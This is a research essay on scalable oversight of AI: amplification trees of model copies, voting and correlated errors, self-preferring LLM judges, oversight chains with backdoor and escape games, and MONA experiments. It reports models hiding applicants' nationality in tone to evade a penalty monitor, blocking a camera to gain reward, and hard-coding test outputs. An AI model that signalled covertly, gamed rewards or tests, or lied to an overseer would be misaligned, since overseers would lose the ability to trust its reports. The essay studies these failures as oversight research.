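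When Wentworth was asked to imagine a group of copies of himself, he thought they would do fine, mainly because they wouldn't use very many copies. He also suspected that most people believe a society of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of those people are wrong.

He accepts that some work splits well, as it does in assembly lines and competitive markets, but he objects that Hugh would need to split nearly everything. If one essential question in the tree can't be split and is too hard for a single instance, Hugh may have no sound way to rate the action at the top.

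### A billion days of thought

The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano how hard a problem a large tree of people could solve if each person had only one day to think. The tree has ten levels, and each person can ask ten questions of the level below.

Christiano answered that it depends on the person, but that such a tree might be "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity, though it might require pointers. He added that most people were less optimistic than he was. cousin_it doubted that the tree could do this, since a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano what people at different levels of the tree would typically do with their day.

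The tree has enough labour. Counting the person at the top as the first level, it contains 1 + 10 + 100 + ... + 1,000,000,000 people, or about 1.1 billion, who together think for roughly three million years. But the person at the top receives only ten answers, and must read them, understand them and reach a conclusion within a day. If the answer is general relativity, someone who began the day without calculus must be able to recognise it by the evening. Pointers let him pass the theory on without reading it, but he can't judge it that way. More generally, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

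Yudkowsky's main objection in 2018 was about the same gap. He imagined agents that each run for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of the day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of a function with many variables. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would convey the idea well enough for someone to design with it.

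Yudkowsky accepted that the agents could do it by following a program that none of them understood, much as an immortal dog could be trained to operate a computer. But the program would then be doing the thinking. He compared this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for replying to Chinese messages. The man can't order the dish he likes, because he doesn't know which message is about food. Similarly, well-meaning agents can't prevent a harmful use of Hessian-free optimisation if none of them can tell what anyone is using it for.

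Christiano replied that he thinks bad behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores best regardless of how it does so, and that he had never argued that a system must be good if all its parts are. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't search this way, combine them into a more capable group that doesn't either, and repeat. He agreed that the plan fails if the group can become more capable only by running a dangerous search. Whether there is another way depends on how far people can break intellectual work into parts, and he wanted to settle that by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

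Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed about one limit. Yudkowsky imagined a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. A programmer could train a second network to produce the result of a long run immediately, then run that network for longer, and so on. If the original network would eventually have stopped improving however long it ran, this process would stop improving at the same point, because the network gets no outside information about which moves win. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as he likes. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them has only a short time.

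Yudkowsky was happier with the idea of a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he believed "could do nice things". But training needs many examples of people at work, and as he understood the plan, it would be impossible to collect enough if each took a month, so the agents in his objection had only a day.

### What perfect copies could compute

In two posts from 2020, Evan Hubinger analyses mathematically which problems a person could get right with help from an ideally trained model. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if the time it needs is at most some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. In EXP, the time can grow exponentially, so one extra symbol might double it. PSPACE limits the memory but not the time, and experts believe that it contains many problems outside P.

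*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* treats the human as a program that can solve everything in P and nothing harder. A training scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, the human has some strategy that makes every optimal model give the right answer. The first post placed approval-based amplification, the close relative of Christiano's 2014 proposal, at PSPACE. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* raised this soon afterwards and gave a corrected list:

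| Class | Schemes shown to reach it |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a person who has no help |
| PSPACE | Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge |
| EXP | HCH with short messages, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP (problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check) | Debate with cross-examination |
| R (everything that a program can eventually decide) | HCH with pointers, market making with pointers |

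In market making, one model predicts what the human will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. The results are lower bounds, so a scheme may be able to do more than the list shows.

A person who can do only easy problems can reach such hard ones by asking copies for help. Suppose a computer program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about a million trillion trillion. Hugh could never follow them all, but he can write the number of any step in 31 digits. So he can ask a copy about the step before, including the neighbouring pieces of the program's memory, and work out the next step himself. This takes him a few minutes, and a copy answering one of his questions can do the same.

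The chain of questions is 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep, so nobody could carry it out. The proof assumes the model has already learned the right answer to every question in the chain. Hugh's few minutes of work then ensure that only correct answers earn the best score. At cousin_it's ten levels, this way of asking would cover about ten steps of the program. If a full description of the program's state fitted into one message, the same tree could cover a billion steps, because each person could divide the run into ten consecutive stretches and pass the result of each to the copy handling the next. The number of steps a tree can cover therefore depends greatly on whether Hugh thinks of a good way to split the question.

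The posts assume that training is arbitrarily powerful, that the resulting model is optimal, and that consulting it during training takes Hugh no time. One commenter objected that nobody can build machines that solve problems far outside P, so nobody can build the optimal models in these proofs. Safety arguments that assume an optimal model won't apply to the models people really train. Another commenter agreed that real models need separate guarantees, but found it useful to know what an ideal one would do.

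Treating people as programs that can solve anything in P is also odd. One commenter observed that he can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. He also said he can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though such puzzles are hard in general. Hubinger described the proofs as something like analogies that help people compare how powerful the proposals are in theory.

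I think a more important limitation is that the proofs don't answer Yudkowsky's concern. In them, Hugh operates a computer one step at a time without understanding the program, which is what Yudkowsky feared. This gives correct answers because someone has already specified the program and the question has a definite answer. Nobody has a program that decides whether an AI's proposed action is wise, and a tree that runs some unknown program doesn't inherit Hugh's judgement of what is wise.

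Later theory has the same gap. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* cites a 1992 result showing that a checker with limited time can verify any computation in PSPACE by questioning a far more powerful machine, even one it doesn't trust. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI explains that when a human is involved, this sort of theory starts with a long procedure, typically a tree of questions, that consults the human and is impractical to run in full. The theory shows how to skip most of the steps, but it assumes that the full procedure would have given a safe answer. The dispute here is about whether Hugh's full tree would give one. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* still lists the conditions under which such schemes have desirable outcomes as an open question.

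### Ideas that take months to learn

Steven Byrnes gives a more specific reason to doubt that a tree of copies could judge the bridge. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he distinguishes keeping track of information from learning new ways to think. When a 15-year-old becomes an expert over 20 years, her brain changes throughout and each change builds on earlier ones, so no set of notes could turn her into that expert overnight.

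Byrnes argues that a machine that copies what people do at a given moment won't thereby copy how they learn. Suppose an imitator watches a program improve at the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of training. The program improves by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. The imitator's own weights stop changing when its training ends, so to continue the improvement it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without making any. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in practice. A language model may be good at imitating Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the month of study in a way that would also work for a field missing from its training data.

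Byrnes proposes training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it questions on the subject along with several textbooks. He predicts that it would fail at any tricky question the books don't directly answer. Such a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes everything it has read through a fixed number of layers. If understanding eigenvalues takes more successive steps than there are layers, the model can't understand them in one pass. On his account, writing notes doesn't help, because at the next token the model understands the notes no better than it understood the textbook. A human student can use her notes because she was learning as she wrote them.

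A commenter replied that notes can do more than this. When a model writes down a conclusion from its last layers, its first layers can use it on the next pass, so the number of layers doesn't limit a long chain of reasoning. Training by reward might teach a model to write explanations that suit it especially well, and to try a different one when it notices that it hasn't understood. He agreed that the models of the time were bad at this. He also thought that AI could automate much of AI research without inventing many deep concepts, because so much remains to be done with existing ones. Byrnes answered that the model's notes just make the textbook longer, and that no textbook could explain eigenvalues to such a model within a single pass.

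If Byrnes is right, Hugh's consultations have a serious weakness. Every instance has the same weights, so whatever one works out can reach the next only as text. Even in a deep tree of instances, each instance would be reading linear algebra for the first time. Hugh can learn, so he could study the subject for three months before rating the bridge, but then the studying would improve his judgement more than the copies did. Reviews that long would also leave the agent with very few ratings to learn from.

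However, the weights of Christiano's agent change as it trains on every score Hugh gives and, in iterated amplification, on the combined answers of many copies. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's objection used this to argue that it doesn't matter if the tree fails at an important problem in one round of training, as long as the next round's agents do better.

Byrnes considers a similar suggestion, in which a model works something out from text and then trains on the result. He says the learning would come from the program that gathers the data and updates the weights, rather than from imitation, and he leaves open whether such a system could work. Another commenter pointed him to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026. This method uses a second network to turn a document almost instantly into changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes thought it was a cool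 idea but didn't count it as the kind of learning he meant.

Retraining can spread an understanding of eigenvalues to every copy only after some group of copies has produced it. In the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, each round reliably produced something new to learn because the overseer always knew a correct way to split the question. If nobody in the tree understands a subject, Hugh would have to discover how to split questions about it and recognise a good explanation when he got one.

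Nobody had carried out the linear algebra test when Byrnes proposed it. A version of it would suit Hugh's case well. Researchers could let copies of the model question each other about the textbooks, retrain the model on their combined answers, and check whether the next round of copies understands any more than the last.

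## How errors spread and are corrected across levels

Even if Hugh splits his question well and every instance interprets its part correctly, the instances will still make occasional mistakes, and a larger tree of consultations creates more chances for them. If a single mistake at the bottom of the tree can ruin the rating at the top, ratings become less reliable as the tree grows.

### Ten answers to a judgement

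Imagine that each judgement uses ten answers and that one bad answer spoils it. Each answer at the bottom of the tree is wrong with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. If q is the error rate at one level, the rate at the next level up is

1 - (1 - q)¹⁰.

A judgement that uses ten bottom-level answers fails about 1% of the time. One that uses ten of those judgements fails 9.5% of the time, and one at the third level fails 63% of the time.

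Many judgements can survive an error by one instance. An instance might be wrong about the speed of the hospital's new software, and Hugh would still reject the change because another instance told him about restored bookings. But Hugh will reject a formal proof if even one instance rejects a step. If each instance has a 0.1% chance of rejecting a valid step, he will reject 63% of valid proofs that are 1,000 lines long.

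The obvious remedy is to vote. Three instances make each judgement separately, and Hugh accepts the answer that at least two of them give. If there are only two possible answers, this changes an error rate of q to

3q² - 2q³,

so 1% falls to about 0.03%. Whether the errors shrink or grow from there depends on the error rate at the bottom:

| Levels above the bottom | No vote, bottom answers 0.1% wrong | Vote at every level, 0.1% wrong | Vote at every level, 0.5% wrong |
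|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.003% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.00002% | 4.1% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | practically zero | 27% |

Deeper trees are more reliable when the starting error is below about 0.35%, because each vote then removes more errors than the next ten answers add. If the starting error is higher, voting only delays the failure. For k answers per judgement, the threshold is roughly 1/(3k²), so an overseer who needs 20 answers instead of ten has to start with an error rate below 0.1%. A vote of five raises the threshold for ten answers to about 1.2%.

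Hugh has to hold a vote at every level. If he lets errors build up for three levels and votes only at the top, most of the voters will be wrong, and the vote will raise the error rate from 63% to 69%. But voting at every level increases the number of answers at the bottom of a three-level tree from 1,000 to 27,000.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann studied almost the same problem when he asked whether a circuit could be reliable if every component sometimes gave the wrong output. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains that a large computation is a long chain of events, and noise might accumulate until the output hardly depends on the input.

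Von Neumann showed that a circuit of unreliable gates can compute reliably if each gate errs less than 0.73% of the time. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) describes his method, which alternates levels that compute with levels that correct errors. At each correcting level, a gate takes the majority of three separate copies of the same result.

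His correcting gates could also fail, which limits the method. If a majority gate errs at least one time in six, its output is always less reliable than its inputs. If a gate errs 20% of the time and its inputs are wrong 40% of the time, its output is wrong 41% of the time. Other researchers proved in 1991 that one in six is the exact limit for tree-shaped circuits of three-input gates. Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs, and their formula gives a limit of about 23% for five inputs.

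Hugh's threshold of 0.35% limits the error in the bottom answers, and assumes that whoever combines ten answers never makes a mistake. If they can make mistakes too, his situation is closer to von Neumann's, and the error can no longer shrink to zero. Suppose that 0.5% of judgements go wrong even when all ten answers are right. If the bottom answers have an error rate of 0.1%, the error rate after each vote then settles at about 0.01%. If more than about 0.85% of judgements go wrong this way, the errors keep growing however good the bottom answers are.

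Language models can achieve this kind of reliability on a suitable task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they made fresh calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. Each call was given only the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

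If each answer is wrong with probability 1 - p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of choosing the right move is at least

1/(1 + ((1 - p)/p)ᵏ).

If the model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the model would have practically no chance of finishing.

But the puzzle has features that most of Hugh's questions lack. Its right answers match exactly, so a program can count the votes, and someone has already worked out how to split the task. Meyerson and colleagues' method also requires the right answer at each step to be more likely than any particular wrong one.

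### Three agents who talk before they vote

Christiano took up the problem in October 2016 under the name "reliability amplification". Combining many agents into a more capable system usually reduces reliability, so he wanted a second procedure to restore it. He imagined an agent that is actively hostile with a small probability ε and well-meaning otherwise. His procedure runs three instances of the agent, lets them talk for a while, and asks each to propose an action. Each instance then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes.

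The procedure fails if two or more of the three instances are hostile, but the chance of that is only about 3ε². Usually, at most one is hostile. Choosing a proposal at random would then leave the failure rate at ε, no better than a single agent, so the procedure depends on whether the two well-meaning instances can tell good proposals from bad ones. If ε is 1% and they let a lone hostile proposal win one time in ten instead of one time in three, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%. Christiano hoped to reduce it further by repeating the process.

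Christiano added the scheme to his code for ALBA, the staged chain of agents, but he didn't consider the problem solved. Voting works in circuits because each gate has one correct output, but an open-ended question may have many good answers. In his example, an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If three instances give three different answers and can't recognise which are good, no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

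Voting on a series of decisions is harder still. Three instances may each have a sensible plan for fixing the hospital's software, but the plans begin with different steps. Once they vote for one first step, only the instance that proposed it knows what should come next. If that instance later fails, the other two can't take over. Christiano says the instances would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

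Instances that vote on proposals need roughly equal abilities, because two friendly humans can't outvote a hostile superintelligence that can talk them into anything. Even if a hostile member can't get its own proposal accepted, it may be able to tip the vote towards the worse of the two honest members' proposals. Arguing and criticising one another also leaves the instances less time to think about the original question, which makes the group less capable.

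Christiano stated the resulting trade-off as a condition. Suppose that one round of combining agents adds Δ′ to their capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while one round of voting takes away Δ from their capability and divides the failure rate by R. The two procedures together make progress if

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

For example, suppose combining agents adds 5 units of capability and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while voting removes 4 units and divides the failure rate by 100. Two rounds of combining and one of voting would add 6 units of capability and leave the failure rate unchanged. If voting removed 12 units, the same sequence would lose 2 units. Christiano thought the condition for a net gain was "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing."

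He also remarked that approval-directed agents already have some protection against unreliable overseers. Suppose Hugh normally rates a sensible action 0.9 and a harmful one 0, but in 1% of reviews bad advice leads him to rate the sensible action 0 and the harmful one 1. The average ratings are then 0.891 and 0.01, so an agent that picks the action with the highest expected rating always chooses the sensible one. An agent that imitated Hugh's choices would choose the harmful action 1% of the time.

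This protection works only if Hugh's failures are rare on the question at hand. If a question misleads him in most reviews, the agent always takes the harmful action. Voting has the same weakness. Rohin Shah commented on Christiano's proposal that the scheme seemed to require a small chance of failure on every input, because combining three agents makes failure more likely on a question that an agent usually gets wrong. Shah realised that Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, but he was still puzzled about where the remaining failures would come from. He expected an agent to fail because of something in a particular input, not by pure chance.

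### When every copy makes the same mistake

Shah's question matters a lot for Hugh, because his instances all have the same weights. Suppose they are wrong 1% of the time on average. They might each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong on any question, in which case a majority vote of three reduces the error to 0.03%. Or they might always be right about 99% of questions and always wrong about the rest, in which case the error stays at 1% however many of them vote. Hugh can't tell which case he is in from the average error rate alone.

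*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simple model that covers both possibilities. Nine workers answer a yes/no question, and with some probability a shared failure raises all their error rates at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each worker normally errs 10% of the time, but 80% of the time on the 2% of questions that cause a shared failure. A single worker is then wrong 11.4% of the time, while a majority of nine is wrong about 2% of the time, and nearly all of the majority's errors come from shared failures.

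Adding more workers barely helps, because the error can't fall below 2%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that something they have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. (If shared circumstances never push them past that point, enough votes still lead to the truth.)

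In a tree, shared errors also accumulate from level to level. Three instances judging the same proposal will probably ask much the same ten questions, so if every copy gets one of those questions wrong, all three judgements fail. In the earlier example, the bottom answers were wrong 0.1% of the time. If half of those errors are shared, about 39% of judgements fail at the third level even with a vote at every level, compared with 0.00002% when the errors are independent. If only a tenth are shared, 9.5% still fail.

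Meyerson and colleagues, who used a model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, had a mild form of this problem. When they tested the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. But over the full million moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Many of these failures came with overlong or badly formatted answers, so the researchers discarded such answers instead of trying to repair them. This worked because the model's confusion showed in the length or format of its answers, but a model with a settled misconception may give a wrong answer that is short and well formatted.

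Majority voting can do serious harm when a model keeps making the same error. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), language models checked the steps of mathematical arguments. On one measure that used altered material, GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 76% to 32% when it took a majority vote over its own answers. The model was applying a bad rule fairly consistently, and voting removed the occasional answers that didn't follow it.

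More reasoning by the same model may not help either. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had models answer 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times each. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was often missing from all 16 attempts. Asking the same model to reason further rarely changed the outcome. Having the model write and run a program corrected more errors than it introduced, at every level of agreement they tested.

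### Questions that defeat every copy

Some inputs would make every copy of an agent fail, and Christiano calls such an input an attack. For example, a clever argument might persuade a well-meaning agent to sabotage its own group, and the same argument would persuade every copy that saw it. He uses the term "security amplification" for the task of building a group that is harder to attack than its members.

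His proposal is to prevent any single copy from seeing a complete attack. The group splits each question into simpler ones until the pieces are too simple to contain anything dangerous. Christiano measures complexity by imagining someone who generates questions at random, using the various methods that a sensible person might use. If this process produces question Q with probability μ(Q), then the complexity of Q is

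-log μ(Q).

A question such as "When did this event happen?" has low complexity because it comes up while answering many others. A long message written to manipulate a particular reader has very high complexity. The proposal works if the simplest attack on one copy is more complex than the questions the group stops splitting. Repeating the process with groups of groups should raise the complexity of the simplest successful attack each time.

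Christiano thought researchers could test part of this directly. One person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce two million. With some effort to look for dangerous questions, their search could be as good as checking 100 million random ones. He would feel fairly safe if the group used only questions common enough to turn up in a sample that size, but unsafe if it relied on questions that turned up once in 10³⁰ samples.

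Some abilities are lost when a task is split among copies. Wei Dai gave the example of translation, which a fluent speaker does without being able to explain how. If no copy may see a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group might know no French and simply recommend a dictionary. Christiano was prepared to accept this, provided the group could still solve difficult problems by using outside sources. People who think Hugh needs to understand a whole subject to judge a bridge will find it very hard to believe that the group could do so, since no copy may see the whole.

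Copies might also be unsafe as a group even if each one's task is safe. Christiano imagines one copy answering "What does the user want?" and another working out which behaviour would best achieve it. Each question is harmless alone, but together they could produce the relentless pursuit of a goal that approval-direction was supposed to avoid. He thought the human operator would need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, not just be sensible.

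### Judges that resemble the author

The mistakes discussed so far have been wrong answers to Hugh's questions. When he asks one copy to assess another's work, the copies can fail together in a second way, because the judge may approve a mistake it would have made itself.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) was an early study of this problem. It defines self-preference as a language model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts by people or other models. The definition applies even if the model can't identify which texts are its own.

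Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much pairs of models agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. Nine models then judged whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct, without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them by this measure. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

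The preference shrank but remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. To establish the cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows a good way to do that.

A model that prefers its own work may also be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. The harmful kind persisted mainly on questions the judge got wrong, and when stronger models erred, they favoured their wrong answers more than weaker models did. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

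Newer results differ between models and tasks. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. It found some self-preference in all the representative models it examined, but relatively little in GPT-4o. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong sign of it when leading models graded responses on child safety. Hugh therefore shouldn't assume that a copy will always favor another copy. The dangerous cases are those in which both copies are wrong, which are also the ones he needs help with.

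### How much a second opinion is worth

An overseer might get better advice from several different models than from copies that share the same weights, but different models also share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected from random choices. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

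Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a group of similar judges is worth. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the estimate is

n/(1 + (n - 1)ρ).

A correlation of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means the judges always err together. Ten judges built from small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93% on one test, but had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

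The closest comparison to Hugh's copies in that study was a pair of judges trained from the same model with different random seeds. Their errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Hugh's instances don't have different seeds, so their errors could well be more alike. This depends on the task, because a second attempt may correct a digit the model dropped at random but won't correct a wrong formula it has learned.

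*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that models trained separately sometimes used the same wrong formula. It examined six cases in which every model agreed on an answer that had been marked wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format, and the other four were shared errors. In one physics problem, all four models made the same assumption about how an object speeds up and calculated 2,500 revolutions, when the reference answer was 3,536.

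Polling more models doesn't help much when they make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select the correct answer. Models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

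Very different models provide more independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the group's value from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies alone. Hugh would have to learn which models to trust on which questions. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers for this, which Hugh could build from the cases he can settle himself.

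### Chains of increasingly capable overseers

Another way to arrange the help is to use a chain of different models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often such a chain would succeed.

They treat each step as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a more capable model, called Houdini, that tries to defeat it. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

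1/(1 + 10^((H - G)/400)).

The chain works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of working is the product of the chances at each step. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time give a chain that works 73% of the time.

Splitting oversight into more steps narrows the capability gap each overseer faces, but it also adds chances to fail. Suppose the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and neither role has an advantage between equally capable players. One step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps succeed 6% of the time. Now suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage between equally capable players, perhaps because a hidden fault is easy to detect. One step then succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58%, and four steps 52%. Adding steps therefore helps only if checking is easier than cheating, and even then, adding too many can reduce the chance of success.

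Engels and colleagues measured how models' skill in each role rises with their general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They then estimated the best chain for a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among a group of players | 13.5% |
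| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the best figure, though a judge could be right half the time by guessing. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. In the code game, more capable Houdinis won more often because they were more likely to produce a working fault, not because they were better at hiding one.

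These are rough estimates from artificial games. The researchers told the models to deceive the overseer, and tested single steps rather than complete chains. They warn that real steps may depend on one another, so errors could accumulate or cancel out. Multiplying the probabilities assumes the steps are independent. If every model in the chain has the same blind spot, an error that gets past the first overseer may get past all the rest.

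Hugh's copies differ from this chain in two important ways. First, they are as capable as the agent they help him judge, so there is no gap to divide into steps, and they meet Christiano's requirement of balanced abilities. Second, because they are copies of one model, they will tend to overlook the same things. An Elo rating doesn't capture this, because it measures only strength, and two equally strong players may overlook quite different things. A chain of different models has some chance of catching a mistake that comes from one model's training, but it relies on weaker models to judge stronger ones.

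Hugh could also check the work without relying on a model's opinion, by reading six lines of code himself or running a program to see whether it double-books a theatre. One such check can correct a mistake no matter how many copies would have voted for it.

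## Whether a consulted copy will answer honestly

A copy that knows the right answer might still give Hugh a wrong one. Suppose one instance proposes the faster booking software, and Hugh asks a second instance whether the change could double-book an operating theatre. The second instance has noticed the problem with restored bookings. If it doesn't mention the problem, Hugh will probably approve the proposal.

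In Christiano's design, the second instance has no reason to keep quiet. It gives the reply that it expects Hugh to rate highest, and his verdict on the software affects only the first instance's score. If Hugh would mark down a reply that left out restored bookings, the second instance scores best by mentioning them, even if this leads him to reject the proposal. An instance with no memory of other runs also can't trade favours, as two dishonest employees might when they cover for each other.

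The argument depends on three conditions:

- Training changes each reply only to raise that reply's own rating.
- No reward for the proposal reaches the instances that gave advice about it.
- Hugh rates dishonest replies lower than honest ones.

Separate rewards make a copy indifferent to the software change, but they don't necessarily make it honest. If Hugh would give "it can't double-book" and "it can, through restored bookings" the same rating, the copy may give either answer. He might even rate the lie higher if he checks it with other copies and they all deny the problem. Each copy then does best by repeating the lie, even if it has no loyalty to the others.

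### Keeping the rewards apart

Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of separate rewards with their step-by-step method, MONA, which trains a step to maximise

immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead uses the rewards that actually arrive at later steps. To compare the incentives, Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Under ordinary training, such chains run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the current ones.

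The same diagram also applies to a consultation. The second instance's reply affects Hugh's rating of the software, but no arrow runs from that rating to the reply's own score. Hugh would add that arrow if he scored the advice by how the proposal turned out.

One of the MONA experiments shows how harmful such an arrow can be. A model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

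With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided the penalties but still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey the nationality through its tone. One Welsh applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, which the model described in its rewritten text as a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and switching the nationality on an application hardly affected its score.

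The researchers then had a frozen model decide each loan from the rewritten text, and used the result of its decision as the new source of approval for the rewriting. The rewriting model went back to signalling nationality through tone, this time to the frozen model, even though MONA still trained each step separately. Hugh could make the same mistake by rewarding advice that led to a successful proposal, even if he consulted only finished versions of the agent.

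In another experiment, an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole on a grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. The agent earned 1 for each block and lost 0.01 for each move, so it could gain by obstructing the camera and pushing in both blocks, provided this took fewer than 100 extra moves. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of the experiment, found a cheating rate of 91.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% under MONA. However, the approval used in MONA came from an ideal overseer who already knew which moves were good.

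It is less clear how much separate rewards contributed to the earlier result in which a model wrote its own programming tests. In an interview, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the model didn't write trivial tests under MONA too, since such tests are correct and the researchers had told the rater to look for correctness. Lindner thought that the rater, another language model, probably also preferred thorough tests. The team hadn't tried a rater that looked only at correctness. He said such a rater would reward trivial and thorough tests similarly, and he expected the model to keep writing the kind it tended to write before training. Here too, separate rewards removed a reason to cheat, but the rater still had to prefer the good answer.

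MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. Lindner told Filan that the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected output without solving the problem, and that the team discouraged this with a penalty for long code. He argued that single-step cheating is easier to catch because a model has fewer ways to mislead people in one step than in ten. But a dishonest reply to Hugh is a single step, in which one instance gives one answer and gets one score. The experiments are good evidence for keeping rewards apart, but they don't show whether Hugh would spot the lie.

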